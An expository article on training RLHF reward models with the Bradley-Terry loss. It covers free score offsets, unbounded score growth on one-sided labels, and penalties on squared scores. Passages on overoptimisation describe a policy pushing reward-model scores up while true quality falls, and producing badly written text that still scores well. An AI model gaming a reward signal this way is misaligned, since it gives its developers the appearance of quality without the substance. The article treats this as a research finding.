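# Penalties on the size of reward-model scores in Bradley-Terry preference training

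## Reward models and the pairwise logistic loss

A reward model (some papers call it a preference model) is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, the score. A higher score indicates that people are more likely to choose the response. Developers of chat assistants use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare responses, and the developers train a reward model to predict their choices. The developers then train a language model to write responses that score well. This last stage uses scores in place of human judgments because it produces too many responses for people to read.

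People labelling data for a reward model compare responses rather than score them, so the data record which response is better but not how good either one is. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games and asked which behaviour they preferred. In some domains, people found comparing easier than scoring, and the comparisons were just as useful for learning what they wanted. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to text and found in early trials that people could not give consistent fine-grained scores.

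### From a language model to a score

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token it computes a long list of numbers, the hidden state, and a final layer turns that list into probabilities for the next token. To make a reward model, developers remove the final layer and attach a linear head, which multiplies each entry of the hidden state by a learned weight and adds up the results. *CRISP* (2026), a paper on reward models for cultural propriety, gives the formula as

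r(x, y) = w · h + b

where x is the prompt, y the response, h the hidden state at the last token, w the list of weights and b one further learned number. Nothing in this formula bounds the result. A score can be 0.3, or −7, or 4,000.

The head can produce a number at every token. In the standard recipe, as described in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), developers keep only the output at the final token, where the network has processed the whole response. The head usually starts from random weights. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues attached a randomly initialized head to a model that had been fine-tuned to write summaries but not yet trained to predict which ones people prefer.

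The recipe has changed little since, but model sizes vary widely. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) and *OR Else* (2026) used the same loss, but *Nemotron-Cascade* built its reward model on a language model with 72 billion parameters, while *OR Else* froze a model with one billion parameters and trained only a small nonlinear head, with one hidden layer, on 8,000 pairs. That head ordered 60 to 61% of its own training pairs correctly, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

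### The Bradley-Terry probability

That loss comes from a model of contests which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each contestant has a positive strength, and the chance that the first beats the second is the first strength divided by the sum of the two. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the form that reward models use. Write each strength as e raised to a score, so that the scores can take any value, positive or negative:

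P(response 1 beats response 2) = e^r1 / (e^r1 + e^r2)

Dividing the top and bottom by e^r1 gives 1 / (1 + e^−(r1 − r2)), which is σ(r1 − r2), where σ is the logistic function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z). This function turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, with σ(0) = 0.5. Christiano and colleagues compare the scheme to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

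If a reward model gives two responses to a prompt scores of 2 and 1, their strengths are e² = 7.39 and e¹ = 2.72. The model predicts that people will choose the first response with probability 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) = 0.73, or 73% of the time. If the scores are 102 and 101 instead, both strengths grow by a factor of e¹⁰⁰, which cancels in the division, so the prediction is still 73%.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of assumptions that leads to the logistic curve. Every response has a fixed true utility, and each annotator adds a personal bias to the utility of each response and picks the higher total. If the difference between the two biases follows a standard logistic distribution, the result is exactly the Bradley-Terry formula. A normal distribution instead gives Thurstone's older model, whose curve has a slightly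 different shape. Researchers usually choose the logistic version because it fits data better and makes the mathematics easier, which are reasonable grounds but don't explain how people make judgements.

Some allowance for chance is certainly right, since Stiennon and colleagues found that researchers on their team agreed on only about 73% of a sample of summary comparisons. Under the formula, however, the chance of human error approaches zero as the gap in quality between the two responses grows. Christiano and colleagues doubted this, and in their version they assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, however large the difference.

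Reward modelling also applies the formula to much sparser data than sport does. Sun and colleagues contrast it with a public chatbot ranking based on more than 1.7 million comparisons between 130 language models, an average of over 26,000 per model. In a typical reward-model training set, each response is compared with one other response, once, which is too little data to estimate a separate strength for each response. The method works, to the extent it does, because the network computes every score from features that many responses share, so a comparison between two summaries of one post also shifts the scores of summaries of other posts.

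### The loss and its gradient

Call the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's the margin, m. The reward model gives the recorded choice a probability of σ(m), and training should make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Taking the negative logarithm turns this into a quantity to minimise, the pairwise logistic loss or Bradley-Terry loss:

loss = −log σ(m) = log(1 + e^−m)

Training averages this loss over all pairs in the data set. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, accurately describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. For the pair above, m = 1, so the loss is −log 0.73 = 0.31 (using the natural logarithm). Scores of 102 and 101 give the same loss. If people had preferred the response with the lower score, m would be −1 and the loss would be 1.31.

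How training changes the scores depends on the slope of the loss. Differentiating log(1 + e^−m) with respect to m gives −e^−m / (1 + e^−m), which simplifies to

d(loss)/dm = −σ(−m)

The minus sign means that a larger margin always lowers the loss. The derivative's size, σ(−m), equals 1 − σ(m), which is the probability the reward model gives to the response people rejected. The loss therefore pushes the two scores in each pair apart with a force equal to the reward model's current error on that pair.

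| Margin m | Probability of the recorded choice, σ(m) | Loss, −log σ(m) | Size of the push, σ(−m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.05 | 3.05 | 0.95 |
| −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

The margin m is the preferred score minus the rejected score, so the derivative of the loss is −σ(−m) with respect to the preferred score and +σ(−m) with respect to the rejected score. Raising the preferred score therefore lowers the loss exactly as much as lowering the rejected score by the same amount. The bias b in the linear head cancels out of every margin, so the derivative of the loss with respect to b is zero.

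*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) calls this weighting "implicit hard-example mining", because pairs that the model already orders confidently contribute almost nothing and difficult pairs dominate. The description is fair, but the "hard" pairs include wrongly labelled ones. A pair whose annotator clicked the wrong button looks the same in the loss as a pair with a large negative margin, so its weight is close to the maximum of 1.

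Some evidence suggests that the weighting matters in practice. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) apply the same loss to a language model without a separate reward model, and the same weighting appears in their gradient. When they removed it, the language model could degenerate.

The push shrinks quickly as the margin grows, but it doesn't reach zero at any finite margin. One would expect most developers to stop training long before that could matter much. Lambert says the most common practice is to train for a single pass through the data, to avoid overfitting. The *Nemotron-Cascade* developers tried longer schedules and found that one pass gave the best results.

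### What the scores are for

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n selection. A language model writes n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user sees the one with the highest score. The language model does not change. Only the order of the scores matters, so adding 100 to every score or multiplying every score by ten does not change which response is selected.

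Developers can also fine-tune the language model on the highest-scoring responses, a method known as rejection sampling. Lambert describes two ways to choose these responses. The first takes the best response to each prompt. The second takes the highest-scoring responses across all prompts, and in Lambert's example with five prompts, it picks two responses to the third prompt and none to the fifth. The second method relies on comparisons between prompts, which ordinary training pairs do not contain.

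The other main use of reward models is reinforcement learning, which adjusts the language model's parameters. The language model, called the policy in this role, writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm changes the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. Without constraints, this tends to go wrong because the reward model was trained on a limited set of responses, and a policy that drifts far from them can produce badly written text that still scores well.

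Developers therefore charge the policy for moving away from its starting model, and they measure the distance with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence: the average, over responses that the policy writes, of the logarithm of the policy's probability for the response divided by the starting model's probability for it. The divergence is zero when the two models agree everywhere. Training then maximises

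average score − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

where β, the KL coefficient, sets the price. For a single response the reward is r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), with π for the policy and π_ref for the starting model. Suppose a response scores 2, the policy gives it probability 0.2, the starting model gave it 0.05, and β is 0.1. The log-ratio is log 4 = 1.39, the charge is 0.14, and the reward comes to 1.86. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the charge. It stops the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps the responses similar to those on which the reward model trained.

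The best possible policy under this objective multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by e^(r/β), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Rafailov and colleagues use this formula as the starting point for their own method. With scores of 2 and 1 and β = 0.5, the ratio of the better response's probability to the worse one's grows by a factor of e² ≈ 7.4. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same factor, but scores of 4 and 2 give e⁴ ≈ 55.

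Best-of-n selection also moves the output away from the starting model, by a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n. This is 1.8 for 16 samples and about 10 for 60,000, the most that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models on its choices, and then selected more and more strongly for the smaller models' scores. The gold score rose at first and later fell. This is overoptimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality stalls or drops. It also happened with reinforcement learning.

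Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the smaller of the KL budget and the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Beyond a certain KL budget, more optimisation therefore does not increase the achievable gain without more comparisons.

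According to Lambert, most reward models have no regularisation beyond the pairwise loss. A sizeable minority of recipes add a term that controls the size of the scores. *ToolRM* (2025), a paper on reward models for language models that call software tools, adds one to keep scores centred on zero, and other recipes penalise the square of every score. The purpose of these terms is not obvious, because the pairwise loss depends only on the difference between two scores. Adding the same constant to every score also leaves best-of-n selection and the optimal policy under a KL penalty unchanged.

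## Why the loss leaves the zero point free and lets scores grow

Adding a constant to every score for a prompt does not change the pairwise logistic loss, so the loss leaves the offset of the scores free. The loss does depend on their scale, meaning how far apart the scores lie, but on typical preference data the loss often keeps falling as the scale grows. A training recipe can fix one of these problems without fixing the other.

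### The free offset

Take any reward model r and add to its scores a quantity C(x), which may vary from prompt to prompt but is the same for every response to one prompt. For a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, the margin becomes

[r(x, y⁺) + C(x)] − [r(x, y⁻) + C(x)] = r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)

If a term C(x) that depends only on the prompt x is added to every score, it cancels when one response's score is subtracted from the other's, so every margin stays the same. The loss depends on the scores only through the margins, so it doesn't change either. This holds for any function C, as long as both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. A reward model whose scores lie near 0 for cooking questions and near 500 for coding questions can therefore have exactly the same loss as one whose scores lie near 0 for both.

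Statisticians who fit the Bradley-Terry model to sports results remove this freedom with a constraint. Wu, Junker and Niezink (2022), in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models*, compare the two usual choices, setting one item's score to zero and making all the scores sum to zero. They prove that the sum-to-zero constraint gives the smallest total variance of the estimated scores, and they recommend it. Developers can't copy this solution directly because a reward model can score any text and so has no fixed list of items to sum over.

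In practice, the offset is mostly accidental. For one pair, the gradient of the loss with respect to the head's weights is −σ(−m)(h⁺ − h⁻), where h⁺ and h⁻ are the hidden states of the two responses. An entry of the hidden state that reflects only the prompt has the same value in both, so its weight gets no gradient and stays at its random starting value. Training the rest of the network as well can shift the offset, but only as a side effect of changes that improve the margins.

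The arbitrary zero point matters when developers combine several reward models. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained ensembles of five and noted that a median or minimum across models is meaningless if each model has its own offset C(x). Suppose two models score response A at 2 and response B at 1, while a third scores A at −1 and B at 1. A cautious rule that takes the lowest score gives A −1 and B 1, and picks B. Now subtract 10 from both of the first model's scores, which leaves its loss unchanged. The lowest scores become −8 for A and −9 for B, so the rule picks A, and the third model's low score for A no longer affects the choice. The mean doesn't have this problem, because the offsets add the same amount to every response's average. Eisenstein and colleagues wanted to use the other rules as well, so they added a small penalty on the sum of the two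 scores in each pair.

### The best margin for one pair

Doubling every score doubles every margin, and this does change the loss. Suppose that 75% of judges prefer response A to response B, and that the training data reflect this split. With m now standing for A's score minus B's, the average loss on the pair is

−0.75 log σ(m) − 0.25 log σ(−m)

The derivative of the loss with respect to m is σ(m) − 0.75, which is zero when σ(m) = 0.75, or m = log(0.75 / 0.25) = log 3 ≈ 1.10. A larger margin lowers the loss on the majority's choices slightly but raises it much more on the minority's choices.

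*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves in general that the expected pairwise loss equals a constant plus a multiple of the average KL divergence between the true preference probabilities and those the reward model predicts. If some set of scores can reproduce the true probabilities, minimising the loss recovers both the probabilities and the margins, so in principle the data determine the scale of the scores.

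But most preference data sets record only one choice per pair. If that choice was A, the second term disappears, and the loss keeps falling as m grows.

| Margin m | Average loss if 75% of labels favour A | Loss if the only label favours A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1.10 | 0.56 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 1.26 | 0.007 |
| 10 | 2.50 | 0.00005 |

A label is one-sided when the data contain the comparison only once, or always with the same winner. The margin that minimizes the loss on a one-sided label is infinite, whatever the judges as a group prefer. Asking a few more people may not reveal any disagreement. If 75% of judges prefer A, four judges chosen at random will all agree 32% of the time.

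### When a finite solution exists

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo studied this problem 23 years before Bradley and Terry's paper. In *Die Berechnung der Turnier-Ergebnisse als ein Maximumproblem der Wahrscheinlichkeitsrechnung* (1929), he wanted to rate the players in a tournament by finding the strengths that make the results most probable. Such strengths don't always exist. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) recounts that Zermelo, and later Lester Ford in 1957, proved exactly when they do.

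Each comparison can be drawn as an arrow from the winner to the loser. A finite best set of scores exists, and is unique apart from the offset, if and only if a path of arrows leads from every item to every other. Comparisons can link all the items and still fail this condition, because the arrows may not lead back.

*MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models* (Hunter, 2004) gives a short argument for why the condition is necessary. Suppose the items fall into two groups, and members of group A won every comparison against members of group B. Doubling the strength of everyone in A leaves the probabilities of results within each group unchanged, since only ratios of strengths matter, and makes every observed result between the groups more probable. The doubling can be repeated without limit, so no set of strengths maximizes the likelihood. A score is the logarithm of a strength, so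 each doubling adds log 2 ≈ 0.69 to every score in A.

Both cases can occur with three responses when each pair is compared once. If A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, the comparisons form a loop, and the loss is lowest when all three scores are equal. If A beat C instead, there is no loop, and the loss keeps falling as the gaps between the scores grow, so no finite scores minimize it.

Fixing the offset does not stop the scores from growing. Wu and colleagues show that the Zermelo-Ford condition is still necessary and sufficient for a finite maximum-likelihood estimate to exist when the scores must sum to zero. In the simplest case, with two responses and one comparison, that constraint forces the scores to be m/2 and −m/2, but their difference, m, can still grow without limit.

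The condition is easy to meet with enough repeated comparisons. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) gives a lower bound on the chance that a finite solution exists. For n items with at least L comparisons for every linked pair, it is

1 − n(n − 1) (κ / (1 + κ))^L

where κ is the ratio of the largest true strength to the smallest. For ten items and κ = 3, the bound is 0.71 when L = 20 and 0.98 when L = 30. When L = 1 it is negative, so it guarantees nothing.

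Sun and colleagues point out that reward-model data typically have N/2 comparisons for N responses, whereas estimating N separate scores takes on the order of N log N. Each prompt then has two responses joined by one arrow, with no links to other prompts, which fails the condition. Asking one person to rank four responses also fails it. The ranking yields six pairs, but every arrow runs from a higher-ranked response to a lower-ranked one, so none leads back.

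Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, derive the fitted probabilities when the condition fails. If a chain of wins leads from one item to another but not back, the fitted probability that the first beats the second is 1. If no chain leads in either direction, as with responses to two different prompts, the data allow any probability. They also remark that when a fitting procedure reaches its iteration limit, it is usually because some of the estimates don't exist.

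*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example of the damage one comparison can do. Three options have true scores of 1, 0 and 0. The data compare option 1 with option 2 a thousand times, but with option 3 only once. The thousand comparisons give a good estimate of the margin between options 1 and 2. Option 1 wins the single comparison with option 3 with probability 0.73, and the fitted margin between them is then plus infinity. If option 3 wins instead, which has probability 0.27, the margin is minus infinity, and a policy trained on the scores chooses option 3, whose true score is 0.

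They prove that for any fixed number of comparisons above 500, there is a three-option problem in which, with probability at least 0.09, the fully fitted scores have an arbitrarily large loss on new comparisons. A rough calculation gives a similar probability. If option 3 appears in one comparison on average, it appears in exactly one about 37% of the time, and 27% of 37% is just under 0.10. The problem disappears with unlimited data and a fixed way of choosing comparisons, so it comes from rare comparisons and not from the Bradley-Terry formula itself.

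### What holds the scores back

If a reward model stored a separate number for every response, complete training would drive nearly every margin to infinity. Real reward models compute all their scores with the same weights, which is the first limit on how much the margins can grow. With a linear head, the margin on a pair is w · (h⁺ − h⁻), with the same weight vector w for every pair.

Suppose the head's only input is whether a response is the longer of the two, and the data contain four pairs from four prompts. People preferred the longer response in three pairs and the shorter one in the fourth. The best weight is again log 3 = 1.10. The head gets the same inputs for every pair, so the loss is the same as if four judges had compared a single pair.

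Suppose the model also scores a second feature, such as an insult, that appears only in the longer response of the fourth pair. If the weight on length is w and the weight on insults is −2w, all four margins equal w, and the loss falls towards zero as w grows. Such data are linearly separable, meaning some list of weights gives every training pair a positive margin. Multiplying those weights by any number above 1 lowers the loss, so no finite weights minimize it.

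Contradictory labels therefore restrain the scores only as long as the network can't fit them. A small head on a frozen model may never fit them, and the *OR Else* head did little better than chance on its own training pairs. A network with billions of trainable weights and some tens of thousands of pairs has far more capacity to fit them. If the hidden-state differences of all the pairs are linearly independent, the head alone can give every pair any margin, and training the lower layers adds far more freedom. No reward model can fit both labels when the same pair is labelled both ways, or all three labels in a loop where A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. But data sets that compare each response only once contain almost no contradictions of either kind, even though human judges often disagree.

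The remaining limit on score growth is early stopping. Training usually makes a single pass over the data, so it pushes each pair's scores apart only about once. Developers hope that stopping there avoids overfitting. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier reports that the loss on test data can get worse after the first pass.

### How fast the scores grow

One pair on its own already shows the pattern. The push on the margin has size σ(−m) = 1 / (1 + e^m). If the margin starts at 0 and moves at a speed equal to the push, solving the equation gives

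m + e^m = 1 + t

where t is training time. The margin reaches 1 at t = 2.7, 3 at t = 22, 5 at t = 152 and 10 at t = 22,035. Once m is more than 2 or 3 it is close to log t. Going from 5 to 10 takes about 140 times as long as getting to 5 in the first place.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that whole data sets behave in the same way. They studied a linear model trained by gradient descent with the logistic loss on separable data. Call the weights that separate the data w*. At any finite w, every pair's push has a positive component along w*, so the pushes can never cancel and training never comes to rest. The loss goes to zero and every margin goes to infinity. Their main theorem gives the path:

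w(t) = ŵ log t + a remainder

For almost all data sets the remainder stays bounded. The vector ŵ, known as the maximum-margin separator, is the shortest vector that gives every example a margin of at least 1. The weights converge to its direction because the gradient from an example with margin m shrinks like e^−m, so late in training only the examples with the smallest margins still contribute. The norm of the weights keeps growing. Between step 1,000 and step 1,000,000, log t doubles from 6.9 to 13.8, and the scores roughly double with it.

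This theorem applies more directly to a reward head than to an ordinary classifier. It covers models with no added constant, and the head's constant b cancels in a pairwise loss. The difference h⁺ − h⁻ serves as the input, and "preferred" is the label.

The loss shrinks in proportion to 1/t, but the direction of the weights approaches its limit only at a rate of about 1/log t. *From Approximation to Emergence* therefore describes late training as a phase in which the weights mostly grow in norm while their direction changes slowly. The ordering of responses can still improve during this phase, which is the best argument for continuing to train.

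It has an odd effect on validation data, the examples that developers hold back to check progress. If the limiting direction gets even one validation pair wrong, the loss on that pair grows in proportion to the scores, so the total validation loss rises like log t. Soudry and colleagues show this happening in a network trained to classify CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs:

| Passes through the data | Norm of the weights | Training loss | Validation loss | Validation error |
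|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.002 | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0.00003 | 1.18 | 8.9% |

The validation loss more than doubled while the network made fewer mistakes. So a rise in a reward model's test loss after one pass doesn't by itself mean that the model has got worse at ordering responses. The loss could rise because a stray label reverses a pair, as Zhu and colleagues describe, or because scores grow on pairs that the model had wrong from the start. You can distinguish the two by the share of test pairs in the right order, which Soudry and colleagues advise watching instead of the loss.

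### From a linear model to a neural network

The same growth occurs in any network whose training loss approaches zero, whatever the architecture or training algorithm. The loss is an average of positive terms log(1 + e^−m), one for each margin m, so it can approach zero only if every margin approaches infinity.

The result about the limiting direction carries over less well. Soudry and colleagues extend it to a deep network in which only one layer trains, provided that the network's units eventually stop switching on and off and the loss goes to zero. A linear head on a frozen language model meets the first of these requirements. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) obtains the same limiting direction for networks of any depth with purely linear layers, but finds that the result does not hold for losses whose tails fall off too slowly. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent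 for Logistic Regression* (2023) shows that the result still holds for large constant step sizes, at which training is no longer smooth.

Developers mostly train language models with Adam or one of its variants, which adapt the step size for each weight separately. In an experiment by Soudry and colleagues, Adam separated a small data set perfectly but hadn't reached the maximum-margin direction after two million passes. It therefore isn't known which separating solution a reward model drifts towards.

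A deep reward model computes each score as the product of its head's weights and a hidden state, so scores can grow if the weights grow or if the layers below the head produce hidden states with larger norms. Hong and colleagues have measured growth in hidden-state norms in reward models.

### Unbounded growth with graded labels

One might hope that richer labels would fix the scale. Some data sets record how much better the preferred response is, on a scale such as "slightly better", "better" and "significantly better". Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, train reward models on such grades by placing thresholds along the line of possible score differences. If the difference between two scores is s, the model gives a grade the probability

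σ(upper threshold − s) − σ(lower threshold − s)

The method learns the thresholds along with the scores, so the scores can still grow. Fixed thresholds would keep most margins within set ranges. A pair graded "better" would need a score difference between, for example, 1 and 2, and only the top grade would have no upper limit.

By their Theorem 3.1, if every training pair already lies between the right thresholds, multiplying all scores and thresholds by the same number above 1 strictly lowers the loss. The loss approaches zero as that number grows, so no finite solution is optimal. For example, if a score difference of 1.5 lies between thresholds at 1 and 2, the correct grade has probability σ(0.5) − σ(−0.5) = 0.24, for a loss of 1.41. Multiplying everything by ten raises the probability to σ(5) − σ(−5) = 0.987 and lowers the loss to 0.013. A pair on the wrong side of a threshold has a loss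 that grows in proportion to the multiplier, so these pairs limit the scale, as contradictory labels do in the two-way case.

To stop the growth, Afsharrad and colleagues add λ times the sum of the squared thresholds to the loss. They plotted training runs with three values of λ for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model trained on HelpSteer3, a public set of graded comparisons.

- With λ = 0, the thresholds grew throughout training, the outermost ones fastest. Scores of preferred responses kept rising and scores of rejected ones kept falling, and the gap widened even more on evaluation data than on training data.
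- With λ = 0.1, the thresholds settled in the end, after several sudden jumps.
- With λ = 1, they settled within the first 100,000 steps.

The scores also stayed bounded in both penalised runs, because exceeding the thresholds raises the loss. On training data, preferred responses ended at around 0 to 2 and rejected ones at around −2 to −4.

This is good evidence that scores keep growing over a realistic, though long, training run of eight passes, but weaker evidence for the theorem's claim about infinity. The theorem assumes that every training pair is in the right grade, whereas the method placed about 85% of pairs in exactly the right grade on the same model and data. Also, a curve that is still rising when training stops could have an infinite limit or just a large one. In a wider search, Afsharrad and colleagues found that values of λ between 0.1 and 5 worked best and that training was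 unstable below that range. They also tried weight decay, the usual way of shrinking a network's weights, and saw no improvement.

They also compare the graded model with one trained on the plain pairwise loss. On RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, the plain model made 433 errors and the graded one 282. The plain model's errors had an average margin of 3.8, with some as large as 20, while the graded model's averaged 0.5. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a margin of 20 in the wrong direction means that the model gave the correct choice a probability of about two in a billion. The graded model is more accurate because it made fewer errors, but the smaller size of its errors is harder to interpret. A model with smaller scores overall has smaller margins on everything, including its mistakes, and the comparison doesn't correct for scale.

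The training scores in the penalised runs are also offset from zero, centring on about −1, and nothing in the method would move them. The thresholds apply only to differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score would change neither the loss nor the penalty.

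## Penalising the square of every score

The most direct way to stop scores from growing is to charge for their size. The squared-score penalty adds to the pairwise loss a small coefficient, μ, times the mean of r² over all responses. With r⁺ for the preferred response's score and r⁻ for the rejected one's, the loss on a single pair becomes

−log σ(r⁺ − r⁻) + μ (r⁺² + r⁻²) / 2

Scores of 2 and 1 have a pairwise loss of 0.31, and so do scores of 102 and 101. With μ = 0.01, the penalty adds 0.025 to the loss for the first pair and 103 for the second. Scores of 0.5 and −0.5 have the same margin and so the same pairwise loss, but their penalty is only 0.0025.

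### The sum and the margin

The example mixes two effects, and a little algebra separates them. For any two scores,

r⁺² + r⁻² = ½ [(r⁺ + r⁻)² + (r⁺ − r⁻)²]

because the cross terms, 2r⁺r⁻ and −2r⁺r⁻, cancel. Write s for the sum of the two scores and m, as before, for the margin. The penalty on the pair is then

μs²/4 + μm²/4

The first term penalises the offset and the second penalises the margin. Scores of 102 and 101 have a sum of 203 and a margin of 1. The first term is then 103 and the second is 0.0025, so almost all of the penalty comes from the offset.

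The pairwise loss does not depend on s, so the first term alone determines the best sum, which is exactly zero for every positive μ. The second term penalises a larger margin, but a smaller margin raises the pairwise loss, so the best margin balances the two and depends on μ. A tiny coefficient therefore eventually centres the scores as completely as a large one, but it shrinks them much less.

The penalty also makes training adjust the constant b in the linear head, which cancels out of every margin. The derivative of the penalty with respect to b is μs, so training lowers b when the average score is positive and raises it when the average is negative. Because b is the same for every prompt, removing offsets that differ from prompt to prompt requires changing the head's other weights or the layers below it.

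With more than two responses to a prompt, the sum of their squared scores equals the number of responses times the square of their average score, plus the sum of the squared deviations from that average. The offset that minimises the penalty therefore puts the average at zero. This happens whether the responses are good or bad, so the scores of two excellent answers to one prompt and two useless answers to another both end up centred on zero.

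### Where the margin settles

Take a pair with a one-sided label. Once the sum is zero, the penalised loss is −log σ(m) + μm²/4. Its derivative with respect to m is −σ(−m) + μm/2, which is zero when

σ(−m) = μm/2

The left side is the push to widen the margin, which shrinks roughly like e^−m. The right side is the penalty's pull toward a smaller margin, which grows in proportion to m. The two sides are equal at exactly one value of m, so every positive μ gives a finite best margin. The last column of the table gives the best margin for a pair whose labels split 75 to 25, for which the condition is σ(m) = 0.75 − μm/2.

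| μ | Best margin, one-sided label | The two scores | Fitted probability of the recorded choice | Best margin, 75% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | – | 1 | 1.10 |
| 0.0001 | 7.84 | ±3.92 | 0.9996 | 1.10 |
| 0.001 | 5.83 | ±2.92 | 0.997 | 1.10 |
| 0.01 | 3.91 | ±1.96 | 0.980 | 1.07 |
| 0.1 | 2.13 | ±1.06 | 0.894 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.67 | ±0.34 | 0.66 | 0.33 |

When the coefficient μ is small, its exact value matters fairly little. If the labels always favour the same response in a pair, dividing μ by ten raises the optimal margin by only about 2, because the gradient of the Bradley-Terry loss shrinks exponentially as the margin grows.

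At μ = 0.01, the penalty lowers the margin on a one-sided pair from infinity to 3.91 but lowers the margin on the contested pair by only 0.03. The difference comes from the curvature of the pairwise loss. On the contested pair, lowering the margin from 1.10 to 1.07 changes the slope of the loss by about 0.005, which is enough to balance the penalty. On the one-sided pair, the loss is too flat at large margins to balance even a weak penalty. A small squared-score penalty therefore mainly lowers the margins on pairs that the reward model already orders confidently, and has little effect on pairs whose recorded labels disagree.

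Recorded disagreement is rare in preference data, though, so the penalty can limit overconfidence but can't identify which confident predictions are wrong. Suppose that 75% of people would prefer response A, but the data contain only one vote, for A. The margin that matches the true preference is 1.10, but the penalised optimum at μ = 0.01 is 3.91, which gives a fitted probability of 98%. Raising μ to 0.46 would reduce the margin to 1.10. But it would also give that margin to a pair on which everyone would agree, and it would shrink the margin on a pair with a recorded 75–25 split to 0.53.

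The penalty may also do little to shrink the scores in a short training run, though it would still centre them. In the one-pair calculation from the previous section, the unpenalised margin doesn't reach 3.91 until t = 53. At a margin of 2, the push from the loss is 0.12 and the pull from the penalty at μ = 0.01 is 0.01.

All these figures assume that each pair's scores can move independently of every other pair's. Some training sets contain rankings instead, so one response appears in several pairs. If people rank three responses and the training code penalises every pair in the ranking, the best scores at μ = 0.01 are 2.86, 0 and −2.86. Neighbouring scores in the ranking are closer together than the two scores in a lone pair, but the top and bottom scores are 5.72 apart.

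A real reward model shares its weights across pairs, so some pairs will end up above the margins in the table and others below. A looser limit on the scores holds for any data set and any architecture. Setting the head's weights and b to zero gives every response a score of zero, so the penalty is zero and the loss is log 2 = 0.69. The lowest achievable penalised loss can't be higher than that, so at the optimum μ times the mean squared score can't exceed 0.69. The root-mean-square score is therefore at most 8.3 for μ = 0.01 and 26 for μ = 0.001.

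This limit covers only the responses in the training data, so the penalty doesn't rule out much larger scores on new responses. If a linear head with b = 0 gives a training response a score of 1.96, it would give 19.6 to a new response whose hidden state has the same direction but ten times the norm.

### The penalty as a prior belief

*ChatGLM-RLHF* (Hou, Niu and colleagues, 2024) describes how Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University trained the chat assistant ChatGLM. It interprets the squared-score penalty as a Gaussian prior on the scores, with a mean of zero. A prior is a probability distribution expressing what one believes about a quantity before seeing the data.

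Suppose that every response's score comes independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation τ. The density of a score r is proportional to e^(−r²/2τ²). Bayes' theorem multiplies these densities by the probability of the recorded choices. Taking the negative logarithm of the product gives, apart from a constant,

sum of the pairwise losses + sum of r²/(2τ²)

The scores that minimise this expression are the most probable scores given the data, known as the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. When each response appears in one pair, the expression is the penalised loss with μ = 1/τ², so a coefficient μ of 0.01 corresponds to a standard deviation τ of 10.

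Statisticians put priors on Bradley-Terry strengths long before anyone trained a reward model. *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026), a survey, traces the Gaussian prior to a 1977 paper by Leonard. Statisticians wanted to solve a problem Zermelo had found, that sometimes no finite set of scores fits best. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022) explains in Bayesian terms why the scores can grow without limit. Fitting without a penalty amounts to assuming a flat prior over all numbers, which places nearly all its weight on arbitrarily large ones.

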